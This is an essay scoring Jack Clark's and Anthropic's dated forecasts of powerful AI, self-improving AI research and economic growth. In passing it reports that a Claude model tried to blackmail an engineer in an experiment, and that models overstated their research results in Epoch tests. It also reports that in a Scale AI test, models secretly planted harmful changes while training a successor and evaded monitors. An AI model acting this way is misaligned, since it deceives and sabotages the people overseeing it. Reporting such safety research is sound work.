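| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
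| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research and development |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row, and he was about right on the length of software tasks. Clark said in October that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. That doesn't show that the company was well ahead of that row, because the amount of code is a poor measure of how fast people work. Greenblatt had pointed out that in 2025 AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, while they reported working only 20 to 40% faster.

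He argued mainly from METR's trend, which implied a time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far below what fully automating engineering would need. He thought that only a breakthrough could close the gap in time, and that breakthroughs of that size in automating software happened about once a decade. He also did not expect AI's help with its own development to close the gap. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

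Several people who replied to the post questioned the trend. One argued that time horizons had recently been doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, and that the gold-medal scores of OpenAI and Google at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fit the faster rate. Greenblatt replied that he expected a doubling time of about five and a half months, and that his timeline for Anthropic would require one of less than a month.

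Another reader checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which uses how long a pattern has lasted to estimate how likely it is to continue. Under this rule, a trend that has held for six years has a 7/8 chance of holding for a seventh and, if it does, an 8/9 chance of holding for an eighth. The chance that it holds for both is 7/8 × 8/9 = 7/9, which leaves about a 22% chance of a break. If half of all breaks are upward, the chance of a sudden acceleration is about 11%. Only some accelerations would be large enough to produce powerful AI, so 6% looks sensible.

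Greenblatt was right to be skeptical about the automation of engineering, but AI reached the top level in mathematics before it could do an AI company's research by itself. His test and Anthropic's list may therefore produce different results in 2027, because a model might match prizewinners in most fields and still be unable to replace a laboratory's staff.

Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, a 50% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.25 and Greenblatt's 6% would score 0.004. If it does arrive in time, Greenblatt's forecast would score 0.88. But the 50% is Greenblatt's guess, and Clark gave no probability, so it can't be used to judge Clark's calibration.

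### Whose interests the forecast serves

Anthropic benefits if people believe the forecast. In the March 2025 submission that contained it, Anthropic called itself one of the ten most valuable private companies in the United States. By December, after a $13 billion funding round, Chhabra was describing it to the Senate as the fourth most valuable in the world. In the submission, Anthropic also asked the government to speed up permits for data centers, buy more AI, and tighten controls on selling chips to China. The first two would help its business directly, and the third would hold back some of its competitors.

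Within days of the Politico interview, Willison wrote that he tends to ignore statements with so much "future-facing hype", especially from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence American policy. He took Clark more seriously than most such sources because of Clark's newsletter. Considering a forecaster's motives and record is sensible before the forecast date, when readers have little else to go on.

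One commenter on Greenblatt's post looked to Anthropic's finances for signs of what the company really believed. It was reportedly projecting $70 billion in revenue for 2028, which the commenter thought far too little for a firm expecting a country of geniuses by then. Others replied that companies keep their financial forecasts low so that they can beat them, and that nobody could fit such an event into a revenue forecast. Both replies are plausible, so the projection is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere.

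Some critics go further and accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering. Amodei came close to answering them in a January 2026 essay, where he rejected "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. His comments explain how he wants to discuss risk, but they can't establish whether the company exaggerates it.

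Clark's behavior at the House hearing is better evidence that he wasn't trying to frighten Congress. Representative Dunn brought up an experiment in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this safety research and publish it openly. But he went on to warn that severe risks could come from Chinese models, which suited his case for export controls.

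### Policies tied to the date

The 50 gigawatts in Clark's House testimony came from the March 2025 submission, where Anthropic had suggested it as a national target for new power dedicated to the AI industry by 2027. For comparison, Representative Torres said at Clark's hearing that the whole country had added a little over 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2024.

Alongside the target, Anthropic forecast that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. The forecast is not Clark's own, and it remains open until the end of 2027. One person who replied to Greenblatt expected training systems to draw only two gigawatts in 2028 and five by the end of 2030.

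Anthropic's forecast about security has proved more accurate. In the submission, it expected dramatic advances within two to four years, particularly in abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The cyber part came true sooner than that. By June 2026, Amodei was writing that Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled" cybersecurity around the world and that biological risks might soon follow.

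Clark also cited the short timeline while Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI laws. He told the committee that he wanted a federal framework, but that states should keep the option of acting if Congress didn't, because very powerful systems would arrive within "single-digit years". A year earlier he had warned against designing policy around one confident prediction, but this argument relies on one only slightly, since keeping that option would make sense even if powerful AI took until 2030.

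The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Anthropic welcomed the plan's promises to streamline permits for data centers and energy, make it easier for federal agencies to buy AI, and keep testing models for national security risks, all of which resembled requests in the March submission. Faster permits can help produce more power, but they don't by themselves supply 50 gigawatts.

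In March, Anthropic asked for export controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip that is especially good at running AI models, but by July the administration had reversed course and was allowing exports to China. Clark told the House committee in September that large-scale exports would speed up Chinese AI during the period when he expected powerful systems to emerge. That warning is too vague to score because he didn't say how much faster China would progress.

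## The dated predictions Clark published in 2026

Clark made his most precise forecast in *Import AI 455* on 4 May 2026, when he gave a chance of about 60% that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. He didn't expect this in 2026, and said that if pushed he would give 30% for 2027. He called the forecast a reluctant view because he wasn't sure society was ready for the consequences.

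Clark worded the milestone in two ways. Near the start of the essay, it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". In the conclusion, it is a frontier model that "is able to" train one. A persuasive argument might satisfy the first wording, but the second needs a demonstration or something close to it. The second is the better one to score because Clark wrote it next to both probabilities. Neither requires the successor to be an improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) described a model that trains "a more powerful successor", which is a harder condition than Clark set.

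### The argument from benchmarks

Clark based his case on public benchmarks of the work AI researchers do. He admitted that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the trend across all of them.

| Task | Early result | Latest result he cited |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9% |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
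| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Time horizon | 30 seconds, 2022 | About 12 hours, 2026 |

A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the training program in the fourth row run four times as fast. The results were less impressive on PostTrainBench, where an AI agent trains a small open-weight model further to raise its scores. The best agents reached 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human researchers made. This test resembles Clark's milestone more closely than most of the others do, and AI was furthest behind people on it.

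He then argued that most AI research is unglamorous. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger and fix what breaks. Occasionally a new idea changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but most progress comes from engineering. An uncreative AI could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

This is somewhat at odds with his reason for doubting 2027, which was that AI research needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, which AI hadn't yet shown "in a transformative and major way". If engineering is enough, a lack of creativity should only delay the successor. Clark seems to have been unsure how much creativity the job requires, and 30% is a reasonable way to express that.

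Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, thought Clark underestimated what was required. According to The Decoder, he expected models to take over the work of junior research scientists but to lack research taste, or the ability to plan a long research program that leads to a breakthrough. He gave no odds, so his forecast can't be scored against Clark's.

### What the probabilities commit him to

Clark's two figures imply that if no model has reached the milestone by the end of 2027, the chance that one does so in 2028 is (0.60 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 43%. In that case he should be less confident about the 2028 deadline than he was at first, unless other evidence has changed his mind.

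The possible Brier scores are:

| When it first happens | 30% by end of 2027 | 60% by end of 2028 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2027 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.325 |
| During 2028 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Later or never | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.225 |

A forecaster who answered 50% to both questions would score 0.25. Clark will do worse than that only if the milestone arrives in 2027, which would probably also be the best outcome for his reputation as a forecaster.

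He also wrote that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that will reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods. This conclusion is too strong to draw from an outcome he considered 40% likely, since progress could just have been a year or two slower than he expected.

### Evidence since May

Anthropic's own figures support Clark. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that share followed a standard S-shaped curve, it would pass 99% around the middle of 2027. But the last few percent are likely to be the hardest, and people were supervising the work Claude led. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

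Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, came closer to testing what Clark thought was missing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it described asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task. In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar failure. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

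AI systems do better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *Import AI 482*, Clark described a test in which agents had to measure a material's thermal properties using a simulator that might have the physics wrong. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled the task reliably at their default settings. Another test, FrontierML, gives agents a small budget to spend on computing power and data for 21 machine-learning tasks. A human researcher raised the average score by 56 points with $10 and by 66 with $200. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it by 45 and 59, so it needed $200 to beat the human's $10 result.

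The autumn's mathematical results are harder to interpret. They included a proof of a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. In *Import AI 480*, Clark credited the proof to a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. It is hard to call such proofs uncreative, so they remove the obstacle as Clark worded it in May. But he had also warned that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI. A computer can check a proof exactly, whereas testing an idea about training requires expensive experiments that may give unclear results. The Epoch result suggests that this creativity had not yet carried over to inventing training methods.

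Clark put more weight on the mathematics and on TasteVal, a benchmark that measures how well a model designs and interprets experiments. Its makers found that this skill had doubled every three months since December 2025. They rated Opus 5.5 above their human experts by a margin equivalent to 2.3 times as much computing power, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose a good problem, which is also part of research taste.

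In October, after seeing those results, Clark wrote that he now thought full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself) was more likely to become possible in 2027, "whereas before I thought it was more likely in 2028". In June he would still name 2028 if pressed, according to Wisdom of Crowds, which recorded a live conversation with him in New York. His May figures had given each year a 30% chance. If his total is still about 60%, the October statement puts 2027 above 30%, but he gave no new number, so a Brier score can be calculated only for the May figures.

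A company might also reach the milestone but choose not to use the capability. Clark reported an experiment in which Scale AI gave models a routine job in training a successor, along with a covert harmful task. The models planted the harmful change in 135 of 374 attempts, and the monitors missed many of them. That is a good reason to keep people involved. Clark's prediction requires only that a frontier model "is able to" do the job, so he could still be right if a company held back.

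Both of the forecasts Clark gave probabilities for are still open. His expectation that it wouldn't happen in 2026 will probably hold, since less than a month of the year is left. He also thought that a smaller, cheaper model might train its successor within a year or two. That hasn't been settled either, but one startup, Mirendil, is already close. In the autumn it described training a large model with very little human effort, and said its own models would partly build the next one.

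### The Oxford list

Sixteen days after the essay, Clark gave a lecture at Oxford that included a list of predictions, each assigned to a month. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* (2026) confirms the event, and Clark published the text in *Import AI 458* (2026). He gave no probabilities this time and described each month as if it had arrived.

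| Date | What Clark predicted | Verdict on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" to advancing science and to potentially spreading bioweapon risks | Right |
| April 2027 | People and an AI system make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize | Open |
| November 2027 | Autonomous companies have revenue in the tens of millions of dollars | Open |
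| November 2027 | Several "human & AI companies" have revenue from hundreds of millions to billions | Too vague to score |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots begin useful work alongside human tradespeople | Open |
| December 2028 | AI systems can design their own successors autonomously | Open |

Clark's second list covered his own life. He predicted, for example, that by November 2026 AI would be managing "some chunks" of it autonomously, which only he can check.

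The biology prediction was already true when Clark made it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with its ChatGPT agent. Clark had told the House committee in June 2025 that models were beating human experts on some biology questions, and had covered a virology test in *Import AI 410*, almost fifty issues before the lecture. The scientific half of the prediction was no bolder, since researchers were already using AI to find drug candidates.

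The companies' decisions were cautious, and neither company had shown that its model could guide a beginner through the whole process of making a weapon. Answering questions well is also very different from succeeding in a laboratory. But Clark predicted only that AI would be "relevant" to a potential risk. That was very easy to satisfy by May 2026, so his prediction was correct but deserves almost no credit for foresight.

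The Nobel prediction may take decades to resolve. Nobel committees often wait that long, and even the unusually quick prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, came about four years after the breakthrough. If nothing has won by 2035, Clark could still say that a prize was coming. A fair interim test would be whether specialists in physics, chemistry or medicine regard some discovery made by April 2027 as a serious candidate. AI's most impressive results so far are in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, so they don't count toward the prediction.

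Some accounts of the lecture changed what Clark had said. The TechCentral.ie headline called a Nobel-worthy breakthrough "possible", while Clark had said the discovery would win the prize, so the headline made him sound more cautious than he was. An attendee, softanimalsiyer (2026), wrote in *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* that Clark predicted recursive self-improvement "by 2028", although his date was December of that year. Clark may have caused some of the confusion, because elsewhere in the lecture he said that AI able to develop its own successor could come within two years, "and possibly sooner", which would mean May 2028 at the latest.

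Someone will have to decide how much human help an autonomous company can have. A business would clearly count if software chooses the products, sets the prices and deals with customers while people only own it and sign legal documents, but it shouldn't count if staff step in every day. So far the public measurements cover much smaller tasks. FrontierML agents can spend $200 sensibly. Clark reported that GPT-6 Astra passed 36% of Realtime-Bench, a set of games and web tasks such as buying a ticket before it sells out, when the clock was running. Strong models passed 70 to 80% when the test paused to let them think. A company run by AI could avoid jobs that need quick reactions, but it would still need to be reliable for months.

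The prediction about "human & AI companies" is too vague because Anthropic seems to qualify already. Clark told the same audience that Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code and that the company felt more like one of 40,000 people than one of 4,000.

The robots need only "begin" to do useful work, so a handful doing paid work rather than demonstrations on real building sites would be enough. They are still weak at understanding what is going on around them, which a robot helping an electrician would have to do all day. Clark reported in October that people scored 93 and GPT-6 Astra scored 54 on a benchmark about what pictures and videos imply but don't show, such as whether a shelf has room for more books.

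The last item on the list repeats the forecast Clark made just over two weeks earlier in *Import AI 455*, but leaves out the 60% probability. The newsletter version is the one to score, because the items on the list shouldn't be read as certainties and "design" is vaguer than the newsletter's "train".

### How soon others would match Mythos

In April 2026, days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, Clark told a conference in Washington that it was "not a special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems "in a few months", and Chinese open-weight models to have the same capabilities "a year to a year and a half later", according to Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

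Clark was right about the other companies. While the White House was still trying to get access to Mythos, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* cited both Mythos and GPT-5.4 Cyber as proof of how dangerous such models had become. By the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was matching or beating Anthropic's models on several scientific tests.

China moved faster than Clark expected. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. That puts them level with the best closed models of March or April, about when Mythos appeared. The year or more in Clark's forecast could start with either Mythos or its first competitors, so the earliest date he could have meant was April 2027. If the average gap holds for Mythos, the forecast was partly right, because the event he described happened but took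 about half the time he predicted.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what one measures. In December the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. On FrontierML, though, it gained 30 points with $200, half as many as Opus 5.5. According to The Next Web, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had also removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. An open-weight model can therefore be weaker at hacking partly because its developer chose to leave such material out.

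### A parallel world by summer

On 22 December 2025, Clark (2025) predicted in *Import AI 438* that by summer 2026 many people who work with frontier AI would "feel as though they live in a parallel world to people who don't". He had just used Claude to build a predator-prey simulation in about five minutes. A similar program had taken him several weeks a decade earlier, when he was learning to code. He thought most people would miss such advances because they lacked the time or curiosity to look for them.

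Some people did feel this way by the summer. In July 2026, *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) quoted Michael Levitt, a biologist who won the chemistry prize in 2013, as "completely blown away" by the past year. Levitt said that AI had gone from the level of a junior research assistant to that of a colleague. Clark himself told his Oxford audience that much of the world seemed to be in denial about what AI could do. The forecast is too vague to score because it sets no threshold for "many" and nobody surveyed people about the feeling it predicts. Clark also predicted that an "AI economy" would be moving very fast relative to everything else by then, but he didn't say how to distinguish it from the rest of the economy.

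### Economic growth

Clark made an earlier, longer-range forecast about economic growth. On 28 March 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how fast the US economy would be growing in ten years. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), Clark gave 3% a year as his bear case and about 5% as his bull case, compared with a recent average that Cowen put at 2.2%. Clark thought there was less than a 1% chance that AI would add nothing. Cowen's best estimate was that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth.

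These numbers were modest for the head of policy at an AI company, and Cowen said he often heard predictions of 20 or 30%. Clark expected AI to create a part of the economy that started small and grew very fast, while large sectors such as healthcare adopted AI slowly. He was also skeptical about machines in the physical world. He had just read a paper in which robot hands succeeded 60% of the time at best, and he said he wouldn't buy a robot butler with that success rate at holding his baby.

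He has since become more bullish. In the Oxford lecture he expected a boom "the likes of which we have never seen", which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of about 5%, since the US economy grew by more than 7% in 1984. In October he told the IMF meeting about a scenario Anthropic had modeled in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030. That would take growth of about 8% a year from roughly $32 trillion in 2026, or perhaps 5 to 6% after inflation if the $44 trillion isn't already adjusted for it. The scenario assumes that AI can do a broad range of tasks by itself and that businesses adopt it quickly. In a note cited by EconoTimes, IMF staff made a similar point about adoption and added infrastructure as a factor.

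Clark presented the $44 trillion as a possibility, so it doesn't replace his 2025 forecast, which stays open until 2035. He had already told Cowen that he had consistently underestimated AI progress and might be doing so again with his forecast of 3 to 5%.
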